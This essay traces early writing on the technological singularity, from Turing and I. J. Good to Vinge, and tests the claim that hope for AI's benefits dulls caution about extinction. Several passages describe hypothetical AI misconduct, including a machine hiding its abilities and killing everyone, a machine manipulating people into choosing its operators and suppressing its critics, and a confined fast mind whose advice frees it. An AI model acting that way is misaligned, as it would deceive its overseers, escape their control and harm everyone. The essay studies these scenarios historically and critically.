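# Hope and Extinction Fear in Early Writing on the Singularity

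## Early singularity writing and the claim that hope breeds complacency

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces an intelligence greater than any human's and human forecasts stop working. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function has no well-defined value, as with 1/x when x is zero. The metaphor reflects the idea that people can forecast a future run by people, because they know roughly how people think, but not one in which something smarter makes the important decisions. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, gave the term this sense.

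People often use "singularity" loosely for two related ideas, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence. An intelligence explosion is one way the singularity could come about. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid human engineers at it could design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one again. Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* describes a "runaway reaction" in which each new generation appears faster than the last. The British statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism. He called the machine that would set it off the ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Most later writers prefer "superintelligence". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of that word has to require superiority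 across many fields, since computers have long beaten people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

Succession is the outcome in which machines replace humans as the leading form of intelligence. It could happen through slaughter, or through a slow handover that people accept or even welcome. An intelligence explosion need not end in succession if people keep control of what they build, and ordinary progress over centuries could bring succession without an explosion. A writer can therefore long for the explosion, and for the cures and riches he expects from it, while dreading succession, or he can be content with both.

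### From Turing to de Garis

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and computing pioneer, raised the prospect of machine rule on BBC radio in 1951. Most of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) is about how a schoolmaster could train a machine as he would a child, with one key for pleasure and another for pain. In the last paragraph, Turing warns of what might follow. He thought that once the method got going, machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He expected them to take control at some stage, as described in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872).

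Turing gave the danger a rough date in another talk, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), which the BBC broadcast on 15 May. Gonçalves (2023) quotes the passage at length in *Irony with a Point*. Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient, such as by cutting the power at strategic moments, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. If the danger came at all, he thought, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which was near enough to cause anxiety. Gonçalves reads both talks as utopian satire aimed at intellectuals who guarded their position. On this reading, Turing wanted machines to surpass such people and spread power more widely as a result, which would mean the earliest warning on this list also contained a hope. Gonçalves concedes that most commentators have treated Turing's irony either as polite humour or as a sign that he was an irresponsible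 scientist.

The word "singularity" appears a few years later in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician by his friend. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Wikipedia credits von Neumann with the first use of the concept for technology, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Ulam was paraphrasing, so the phrase may be his own, and he did not mention machine intelligence. Von Neumann's 1955 essay in Fortune, *Can We Survive Technology?*, shows that he was worried about technology in general. He wrote of a "rapidly maturing crisis" and blamed it on a world that had become too small and too badly organised for the progress taking place in it.

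Five later writers then took up greater-than-human machines directly:

- 1959 to 1965: I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, described the intelligence explosion in a lecture of 1959 and again, in the version that people still cite, in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965).
- 1988: Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children*. The title is his name for intelligent machines seen as humanity's descendants.
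- 1993: Vernor Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented "The Coming Technological Singularity" at a symposium that NASA sponsored.
- 1996: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American teenager who would later become one of the best-known voices warning of extinction by AI, put his essay "Staring into the Singularity" online.
- 2005: Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who had spent years trying to build artificial brains, published *The Artilect War*. "Artilect", short for "artificial intellect", is his word for a godlike machine.

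### The complacency claim

According to the complacency claim, hoping for AI's benefits causes people to discount its dangers. Suppose Ruth, a forty-year-old programmer, has an inherited muscle disease that no drug can slow. She reads that superintelligent machines could find a cure within a few years of their arrival. From then on, any argument that such machines might kill everyone is also an argument for delaying her cure. Even without lying to herself, she may judge the case for danger more strictly than the case for the cure, or stop reading it sooner.

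Hopes like hers are common enough to have critics. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attacks the belief that a superintelligence would cure cancer and defeat ageing within a few years. The writer argues that language models learned from billions of examples of human writing, but nothing comparable exists for the chemistry of the body. He adds that nobody can speed up a trial that must follow patients for decades. He may be right, but the complacency claim does not depend on it, because an unrealistic hope could dull a person's caution as much as a realistic one.

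In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that lapses of judgement matter so much because if people destroy the world, they will most likely do so by mistake. Hardly anyone would choose to destroy it, since even the greedy and the reckless need a world to live in.

People who make the claim about AI tend to assert one part of it. In *Focusing on longevity research as a way to avoid the AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the writer argues that AI researchers press on, although even the most optimistic of them put the chance of catastrophe above zero, because ageing will kill them anyway and they feel they have "nothing to lose". *Transhumanism*, an article on human enhancement in The Conversation, similarly argues that AI laboratories race towards human-level machines, despite warnings of extinction, because they see such machines as the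 way to take charge of human evolution. A contributor to illuminem, an online opinion platform, complains that optimists, many of them designers and entrepreneurs, dismissed his warnings because they preferred a bright future.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a more careful version of the claim in *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, drafted in 2018, which lists well-replicated errors of judgement that could mislead a team about its own system. One is optimism bias, the tendency to think oneself less likely than one's peers to get cancer, divorce or crash a car. Critch suggests that developers might likewise trust their own system more than other people's, or assume that it could never harm them personally. They could have this bias without hoping for a cure. He comes closer to the complacency claim in an aside, where he guesses that exaggerated fear is not holding AI back,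 because researchers are well funded and "generally optimistic about the benefits of their work". He does not try to separate the effects of money and hope. The cognitive scientists Davies and Roy-Stang similarly argue that the general public's biases could affect how it sees AI's risks.

None of this measures hope and caution in the same people. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that there was no evidence that the wish to defeat ageing was driving the AI race. The writer agreed. He said he was speculating and that evidence would be hard to get because so few people admit that they want to live indefinitely.

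The AI researcher Jan Kulveit proposes a different mechanism in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). He argues that thinking about the end of humanity is painful, especially for people who are building the technology and want to think well of themselves. They therefore have a reason either to play down the possibility or to find a story in which it is a good thing. The attraction of the cure would distort Ruth's judgement, whereas in Kulveit's account the distortion comes from the pain of thinking about extinction, which someone who expects nothing good from AI could feel just as strongly.

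### Noticing, estimating, judging, acting

Hope could make a writer less cautious in four ways. The writer might overlook a danger, underestimate its probability, underestimate its severity, or fail to act on it. Each failure would affect an essay about superintelligent machines differently, and a historian can look for these signs in real texts.

Such a search is limited because the complacency claim is about causes, and a text doesn't show what its writer would have thought without the hope. One hopeful writer who saw the danger clearly would refute the claim that hope always blinds people to it, but not the claim that hope makes such blindness more likely, just as one healthy smoker doesn't refute the link between smoking and lung cancer.

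If hope stopped Ruth from noticing the danger, her essay would describe the cure and the end of other diseases without discussing what else such a machine might do. Perhaps she would mention lost jobs, or criminals with clever software, but leave out extinction. The campaign group PauseAI suggests that such gaps arise partly because most people know about threats to humanity from fiction, where the struggle ends happily. The omission is weak evidence, however, because a writer may leave out a danger that lies outside his subject. A later admission that he had overlooked it while he was hoping would be stronger evidence, since it would link the omission to the hope.

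Tim Urban's *Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2015), published on his popular blog Wait But Why, counts against the claim that hope breeds complacency, because Urban raised extinction unprompted and worked out how it might happen. He tells the story of Turry, a machine whose only goal is to write notes in ever better handwriting. As its intelligence grows, Turry realizes that people could switch it off and that their atoms would make useful raw material. It hides its abilities, gets an hour on the internet and within a month kills everybody, without any hatred. Urban also cared a good deal about the benefits of AI, as his remarks about death show.

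If hope affected Ruth's estimate of the danger, she would mention extinction but call it very unlikely. A double standard about the machines' abilities would suggest this influence, though a low estimate alone would not. For example, she might assume that the machines could cure a disease that medicine has failed to cure for a century, then assume a page later that any engineer could outwit them and switch them off. Psychologists use the term "desirability bias" for judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. The claim would look weaker if Ruth gave the danger substantial odds, or if she used the same assumptions about the machines' abilities throughout her essay.

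Low estimates also have other causes. Wilks doubts that superintelligence will arrive as Bostrom imagines, because he finds it unclear why such a machine would keep its goals fixed for ever, or why several of them would fight when they could cooperate. He does not base this doubt on any hope for what AI will bring, and he adds that none of it is grounds for being sanguine about AI's potential for harm. Dread can also lower estimates. In 1950 Turing listed, among the objections to thinking machines, the view that the consequences would be too dreadful, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". According to the summary in *Alan Turing's Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2011), he thought this too trivial to need an answer. The people he had in mind hoped that the machines would never come, and that hope led them to decide not to believe in the danger, as Ruth's might.

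Judging how bad extinction would be is a matter of value. Ruth could accept that succession is likely and write that it would not be so terrible, since the machines would carry human knowledge forward. Urban caught himself thinking something similar. In a passage that the LessWrong writer quotes, he first calls for as much time and caution as the work requires, then thinks about "not dying". Humanity's art then seems less impressive to him, other people's laughter becomes annoying, and future generations stop counting because they do not exist yet. He is joking at his own expense, but his thoughts follow exactly the order the claim predicts. He does not come to think extinction is less likely, but he minds it less. A text would count against the claim at this link if its writer hoped for a great deal and still called human extinction a catastrophe, with no consolation attached.

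Some writers may also be calm about succession because they have thought it through. A commenter on Kulveit's essay objected that many people reach such views by thinking seriously about value and consciousness, and that anyone can dismiss an opponent's belief by pointing to its emotional rewards. The commenter noted that the economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that belief in AI doom appeals to people because it makes them feel they know a momentous secret. Kulveit replied that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had described, and that arguments in this area are loose enough to support nearly any conclusion. When reading old texts, it is useful to ask whether the writer's view of human extinction softened as his hopes grew, or whether he had always held it for other reasons.

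Hope may still affect how Ruth acts. She may see the danger, estimate it soberly, think it horrible and still want the laboratories to hurry. In an invented example, a rushed programme gives her a 60% chance of a cure in time and carries a 10% chance of killing everyone, while a careful programme cuts that danger to 1% but finds the cure after her death. Rushing is her only chance of survival, but it adds nine percentage points of risk for the world's eight billion other people, or about 720 million expected deaths. Ruth can do these sums correctly and weigh her own life against theirs, and her hope can still make her less cautious. This is the "nothing to lose" reasoning of the LessWrong post, and it explains the post's unusual proposal that medicine should reverse ageing first, so that AI researchers would have long lives to lose and might slow down.

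In a text, failure at this link shows when the writer asks people to do less than the danger he describes would require. Fatalism can produce the same mismatch, because a writer who thinks the machines are inevitable has little reason to propose anything. A recommendation that goes against the writer's own hopes would be evidence to the contrary. For example, one reader of the mini-rant on longevity argues at length that a superintelligence under proper control could quickly develop a cure for ageing, yet in the same comment he calls for a pause before anyone builds one, because it would be dangerous. Such recommendations are easy to make, though, and a researcher can urge restraint in print while he continues to build.

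## I. J. Good, 1959 to 1998: the machine that would save humanity or end it

I. J. Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines for about forty years, and his hopes and fears shifted over that time. His wartime work gave him good reason to expect a lot from computers. At Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, he was Turing's chief statistician and worked with Colossus, an early electronic computer that helped to read German messages. The documentary film-maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, suggests that Good hoped a cleverer machine might save the world a second time. Barrat admits, though, that the codebreaking did not lead directly to the idea of an intelligence explosion.

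### "Utopia" or "extermination"

Good described the explosion in a lecture at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, in December 1958. IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it is a sceptical review of the Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to recognise shapes without precise programming. Good credited Rosenblatt with choosing a good name and attracting a lot of publicity, but wrote that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems.

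Near the end, Good asked how much money artificial brains deserved, so he had to guess when they would work. He guessed that a really useful one would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1988. The estimate assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. The huge number of neurons in the human brain was a reason for doubt. But he expected electronic parts to work perhaps a million times as fast within ten years, and he thought engineers could select good designs far less wastefully than evolution had.

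He then wrote that a machine good enough to design a better one, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, would set off an "explosion". People would hand every problem of science and technology to the machines and no longer need to work. The result could be "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on "how the problem is handled by the machines". The important thing, he wrote, would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings".

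Good put the best and worst outcomes in the same sentence and did not say which was more likely. He also left the choice between them to the machines. People could influence it only beforehand, by setting the machines' aim, and he did not explain how they would do this. It would be especially hard with the kind of machine he favoured, part ordinary computer and part random network. Nobody would program the network's behaviour line by line, so trainers would have to reward it for correct responses. Earlier in the lecture, Good distinguished understanding from "merely behaving right", citing an excellent swimmer at his school who could not explain how he swam. A machine might similarly learn to behave helpfully without having the aim of helping, but Good did not make that connection.

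He did recommend one precaution, which was to do more work on programs that simulated intelligence on ordinary computers. He suspected that artificial brains would be of little use until they were nearly large enough to set off the explosion, in which case the world would pass quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many "exceedingly good ones". Simulation programs might be useful sooner, and working on them would lengthen the transition and give people "a chance to adapt". This advice concerned the order of research and did not require anyone to delay the final machine.

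### An oracle under the United Nations

Good's next account, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a collection that he edited in 1962, does not mention extermination. His route to the explosion starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. If engineers could build that, he reasoned, they could probably build one with a baby's latent intelligence at many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for slightly more money. They could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a much larger and more economical one.

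Medicine would then make "giant strides every month", and human scientists might have to take a lesser role. The dangers Good described came from this success, because eliminating disease would cause overpopulation and the efficient robots that the machines designed would cause unemployment. He expected the machines, if properly "motivated", to suggest political and economic remedies.

Good considered the objection that nobody can motivate a machine that feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain. The missile shows that a machine can pursue a target without feelings. But it is much simpler than the people who aim it, so it is no evidence that engineers could choose the target for a machine cleverer than themselves.

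Good came close to this difficulty when he noted that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He treated the machine's selfishness as an obstacle to progress, but a machine that resisted replacement would presumably also resist being switched off, and enlarging it would make it harder to overrule.

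The remaining danger was conflict between machines. To prevent it, Good wanted the world to end up with a single "futuristic" oracle under United Nations control. If America and Russia built the first two, he imagined the oracles meeting at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably deciding to join together. He called this a possible route to world government. But the machines would be making the most important political decision themselves, and Good did not say how the United Nations would control the combined oracle.

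Good guessed the date would be 1978, and he thought the machine would be worth its price. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case specially bred geniuses would be the main hope of rapid progress, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. In a note he wondered whether a very large brain, real or artificial, might be "mentally unbalanced", then said that the evidence had more acceptable explanations.

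Good remembered the 1959 lecture, since he cited it in his notes as a source for the explosion. Perhaps he was too hopeful about medical progress to think of extermination, or perhaps he thought the subject out of place in a playful chapter that ends its account of world government with the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!"

### The argument of 1965

Good was working on his most famous paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), at almost the same time. According to his own note on its history, reproduced in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, he based the paper on talks from October 1962 and January 1963, completed a draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The paper opens with a much stronger claim than he had made before: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

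The next sentence is about the need to understand the human brain, so Good did not immediately say what threatened survival. Barrat suggests the threats were the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, and lists the Cuban missile crisis and the assassination of President Kennedy among the events that may have influenced Good. Kennedy died seven months after Good completed his draft, so the assassination probably did not influence the sentence. The missile crisis is a more plausible influence because it happened in the same month as the first talk. Good later connected the sentence with the Cold War.

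His argument for the explosion takes up one paragraph:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
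5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, on one condition about its docility.

Good's definition is stronger than his argument needs. A machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could start the process, even if it were poor at persuasion or politics. Good's machine would also be better than any human at those, which matters for controlling it.

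The fourth step is less certain than "unquestionably" suggests. Suppose each machine designs a successor that thinks twice as fast, and the first design takes ten months. If every design requires the same amount of work, the second will take five months, the third two and a half, and the whole infinite series twenty months. If each design requires four times as much work as the last, the second will take twenty months and the third forty, so progress will slow down. The five steps don't establish which case is closer to the truth.

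Good also answered the computer pioneer B. V. Bowden's objection that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary human ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build one, they could for double the cost build an ultraintelligent machine, one that could make all later inventions.

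Good gave the machine's value its own section, on pages 33 to 37 of the volume. In a passage that Barrat quotes, he wrote that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men". He expected people to fear and respect the machines, and perhaps even to love them. He added that these remarks might seem fanciful to some readers but were "very real and urgent" to him.

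### The docility proviso

The fifth step holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction was sometimes worth taking seriously.

A willing machine would not be enough to meet the condition. A way to control something that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would have to exist, and the machine would have to be able to find it and explain it honestly and completely. People would have to understand the explanation well enough to carry out the method, and the method would have to keep working as the machines improved.

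Good gave a reason to worry about later generations of machines in his abstract. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and his "subassembly" theory of how groups of brain cells work together to partly explain its behaviour. But ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" People might therefore depend on a machine they partly understood to tell them how to control machines they did not understand at all.

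Relying on the machine to explain how to control it is circular. People need a method of control because they can't be sure that the machine will obey them, but they can trust its account of the method only if they already know that it is trying to help. Suppose only one accountant understands a company's books, and the directors ask him to design the audit that would catch him stealing. The directors can't tell whether the audit is sound, because a thief would leave a gap that only he could see, and his audit would find nothing, just as an honest accountant's would.

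The audit could still be useful, because an honest accountant might be tempted later, or a thief might take over his job. Likewise, an initially docile machine could tell people how to keep it docile as it improved, or how to make its successors docile. The words "docile enough" allow this reading, in which modest obedience at the start would be enough to secure the rest. But the builders would have to supply that first obedience, as Good had implied in 1959 when he said that they should give the machines the aim of serving people.

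People might also check the machine's answer without trusting it, as a student can check a proof he could never have discovered. Good's ideas suggest this would be difficult. In a note to the 1962 chapter, he observed that people tend to credit a machine with judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected to train machines by reinforcement, and he thought this was liable to lead suitable machines to make such judgements.

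The flyingpenguin blogger objects to the word "docile" because it reminds him of men who feared educated women and of oppressors who denied schooling to the people they ruled. He would rather measure the losses that machines cause than limit their intelligence. His comparison assumes that the fear of ultraintelligent machines is equally baseless, but Good was asking whether it is.

Control takes up little of the paper. Neither the abstract nor any of the ten headings in Good's table of contents mentions it. The section on the machine's value is followed by about forty pages on communication, meaning, recall and groups of brain cells. That is understandable in a technical paper about building the machine. Still, Good gives the condition only half a sentence, although if survival depended on such a machine, it also depended on meeting that condition.

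### How the proviso disappeared

Later in the same paper, Good himself left out the condition that the machine be docile. He wrote that it was "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, and that it would be "the last invention that man need make", since it would lead to an intelligence explosion that would transform society "in an unimaginable way". The passage appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* writings without any mention of docility.

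Good may have felt that he had already made the point, but the omission changes the argument. In the original paragraph, people can stop inventing only if they still control the machine they have made. In the restatement, the explosion alone is reason enough to stop, even though a disobedient machine would set one off as easily as a docile one.

People who quote Good often cut the condition too, as Barrat points out. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) ends the famous paragraph at "ever make", with a full stop in place of Good's comma, and organism.earth does the same. MIRI studies the dangers of superintelligence, and its FAQ also explains how a superintelligent machine might exterminate humanity. MIRI had no reason to make Good sound complacent, so it probably just wanted a shorter quotation. Even so, a reader who knew only the shortened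 version would think Good had no reservations.

Some writers do quote the sentence in full. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper do so in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, on Santa Clara University's website. Vinge (1993) also did so in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, where he complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences".

### Operators, "Ludditeniks" and a world of zombies

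Vinge's complaint applies better to the 1965 paper than to Good's work as a whole, because Good pursued some of those consequences five years later. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, emphasised both the promise and the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline posted on LessWrong, quotes the main passages. Good argued that even a small chance that the machine would arrive soon justified discussing it, because the repercussions would be "so enormous, good or bad". He hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

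He also explained why people could not just switch the machine off. It could recommend its own operators, suggesting that they be well paid and chosen from older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. Next it could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and later, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, if possible, as they should watch that of politicians.

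Good's 1970 account is hard to reconcile with his proviso that the machine be docile, because a machine that could manipulate people into giving it the operators it wanted could also give them a method of control that did not work. In 1962 he had welcomed political advice from machines as a remedy for the problems they caused, but in the 1970 account the machine takes power by giving advice.

Good then considered what would happen if the machines took over and humans became extinct. The society of machines would carry on in a complex way, but if machines cannot be conscious, it would be "only a zombie world" with nobody to take an interest. He thought this would perhaps not be as bad as many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. He suggested that those societies had negative utility, whereas a zombie world would have zero utility and was "hence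 preferable".

Good's comparison is narrow because a world worth zero is better than a miserable society but worse than any society in which life is worth living. He did not claim that humanity as a whole had negative value, or that people should let the machines replace them.

In 1982 Good returned to the idea of asking the machine for help. He wrote that philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to solve their problems, and that people might need the solutions to design an ethical machine. One approach that "cannot be ruled out" was to build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the solutions. As with docility, people would need to trust the machine before they could rely on its answer.

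### The 1998 note

In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. In the lines that Barrat quotes, Good recalled writing the opening sentence of the 1965 paper "during the Cold War", and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition meant that people could not prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings.

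The evidence for this change of mind is fairly good, but it comes through one person. Nobody read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks that probably only Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for some thirty years, knew it existed. Before she found the document among his papers, she told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. Her memory gives the text some support, though she may have been remembering the same document. The quoted passage also repeats a remark from the 1965 abstract, that man will probably construct the "deus ex machina" in his own image.

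Barrat's book warns that AI may end the human era, and he was pleased to find an ally. He is also not always reliable about dates. He dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to the early 1960s, after IBM asked Good in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, but Good had already described the idea in his 1958 IBM lecture. These are reasons to doubt Barrat's interpretation of Good's note more than his transcription of it. He calls the note a U-turn, but Good had named extermination as a possible outcome forty years earlier. Good also wrote only that he "suspects" extinction is the right word, which is weaker than a prediction.

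Virginia Tech, Good's university, reissued the 1965 paper in 2005, and the abstract still opens with the claim about survival. This is only weak evidence that he hadn't changed his mind, because reprints normally reproduce the original.

The note does show a clear change in Good's view of governments. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to unite, and in 1970 he had proposed a "press-button peace" based on computerised international cooperation. By 1998 he believed that rivalry between countries would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

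### Where hope may have affected his caution

Good's case counts against the idea that hope stops people from noticing the danger, since in 1959 he named extermination as readily as Utopia. The best evidence for the idea is his 1962 chapter, where he was most hopeful and left out extinction, although he already knew of the danger.

Hope may also have influenced his estimates. He was a Bayesian statistician, used to expressing beliefs as probabilities. His friend Golde Holtzman told Barrat that Good had even raised his probability for the existence of God from zero to 0.1. Yet when he gave dates and costs for the machine in 1959 and 1962, he gave no odds of extermination. In 1962 he also credited the machines with enough political skill to unite the world, while assuming that the United Nations could control them. Hope might produce such a double standard. It was gone by 1970, when he cited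 the same political skill to explain how a machine would defeat its operators.

Good's remarks on the zombie world bear on how bad he thought extinction would be. They offer some consolation, but it comes from his low opinion of many past societies, not from anything he expected the machines to achieve.

In 1965 Good called for the early construction of a machine that he knew might not be docile, and in the paragraph where he raised that problem he offered no method for solving it. The reason he gave for building it was survival, though his call can look like hope overriding caution. Someone who thought humanity had a 40% chance of destroying itself without the machine, and a 20% chance of dying because of it, could sensibly want it soon, provided that it removed the other dangers. If he later raised the second figure to 60%, he would want the opposite. Good gave no such figures, but his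 opinion seems to have moved in this way. On this reading, fear of one catastrophe led him to accept the risk of another, and the complacency claim would blame hope for what fear had done.

His practical proposals do not follow the pattern the claim predicts either. Good suggested lengthening the transition in 1959, United Nations control in 1962 and an association to consider safeguards in 1970, all while he still expected great benefits. In the lines Barrat quotes from 1998, when Good seems to have lost that hope, he recommended nothing.

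## Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay: the happiest dream and the worst case

Vinge thought Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but not what it meant for people. An ultraintelligent machine, Vinge wrote, would not be humankind's "tool", any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He had probably not read Good's 1970 paper, because his only sources from Good are the 1965 paper and a rule he remembered from the 1960s but could not trace.

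Vernor Vinge subtitled his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era". In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

### Four routes and a window

Good had imagined a machine. Vinge listed four ways in which technology could produce an intelligence greater than any human's:

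- Engineers could build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, could "wake up" as one superhuman mind.
- The link between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves would count as superhuman.
- Biologists could improve the human intellect.

The first three routes depend on better hardware, so Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computers over the previous decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030.

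Vinge knew how rough the hardware estimates were. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on building a machine that thinks. Some participants believed that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most expected machines to match the brain in ten to forty years, and a few thought the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap takes fifteen years to close and a ten-billionfold gap takes about fifty, so machines would catch up between 2007 and 2042. Vinge also expected the software to need many false starts, so machines would become self-aware only after the hardware was well past the brain's power. In setting 2030 as his latest date, he therefore assumed either a fairly quick catch-up or success by one of the other routes.

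Vinge thought the Singularity might never come if computers were still vastly less powerful than the human brain. Chip design would become too complex for people to manage, computers would stop improving, and the result would look like a golden age, even though progress had ended.

Vinge expected events to move quickly once a superhuman mind existed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. Humans can imagine the results of an action beforehand, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would outpace humans in the same way. But this applies only to problems that thinking can solve. A drug for a muscle disease, for example, would still have to go through slow human trials, unless the machine could simulate a body well enough to skip them.

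Vinge guessed that the new era would be under way a month or two after the event, or perhaps a day or two. He admitted that, for all his "rampant technological optimism", he sometimes felt he would be more comfortable viewing it from a thousand years away than from twenty.

### Why he thought nobody could prevent it

Vinge accepted that machine minds might be impossible, as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued. But if the Singularity can happen, he wrote, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear" of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets it first.

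This argument is stronger because there are four routes to the Singularity. A government could forbid a project to build an artificial mind, but the Singularity might also come from better search tools, artificial limbs or office networks, which hardly anyone wants to forbid. Vinge (2010) counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers on the various routes, many of whom did not know they were working toward the Singularity. The argument also has some historical support, since the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972 and went on developing them in secret.

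Still, competition gives a government a reason to build the machine only if winning seems worth the danger, and it wouldn't if the government expected the winner to die along with everyone else. Vinge is right only if at least one capable builder is unafraid of the machine or fears a rival more.

Vinge also treated a ban as useless if it could not prevent the Singularity, but such a ban might still delay it. He wished he were further away from the Singularity, so a few extra decades would have been worth something to him.

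In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on the essay from thirteen writers. In his replies, Vinge described a possible race between two countries, each with a programme to build a military super-intellect and each convinced that whoever succeeds first wins for ever. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours of the race both take very big chances. Vinge wrote that this "might be a real extinction event". The rivalry that he thought made the Singularity unavoidable could also produce its worst version. Vinge did not propose a treaty, though this danger gives the two countries a reason to seek one.

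### The prisoner's advice

If nobody could prevent superhuman machines, people might still be able to control them. The engineer K. Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, agreed with Vinge that such machines were coming and posed a threat. But he argued that people could confine them physically or build rules into them, so that people could safely examine and use the machines' results.

Vinge imagined a person confined to a house, with limited contact with masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's time, or a couple of minutes of the masters' time, the prisoner could think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Vinge called this kind of mind, human but very fast, "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would also think better, as a human thinks better than a dog however fast the dog's brain runs, and would presumably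 be even harder to confine.

Thinking faster gives the prisoner more time to plan, but no new information about his masters. If he thinks a million times faster than they do and one of them takes a minute to answer, he waits almost two years for the reply, and he may need many replies to learn what persuades that master. He must also want to leave, which Vinge took for granted by asking human readers to imagine themselves confined to the house.

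The owners can further protect themselves by limiting what they ask for. If they ask only for proofs of theorems, they can check each one without trusting the machine. But they cannot fully check a new drug, a battle plan or a reform of the banking system without using it, and using it may let the machine escape. Good's machine of 1970 took power in much this way, by recommending its own operators. Confinement therefore becomes less secure as people use the machine more. Vinge's claim that confinement is "intrinsically impractical" is too strong for a machine that only proves theorems, but about right for one that its owners expect to make them rich.

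### The slave with rules

Drexler's other method was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that forbid Isaac Asimov's fictional robots to harm people. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. He still found the idea wonderful. He pictured a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, who could grant every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over. He added that one of his own wishes might be to become a god like this himself.

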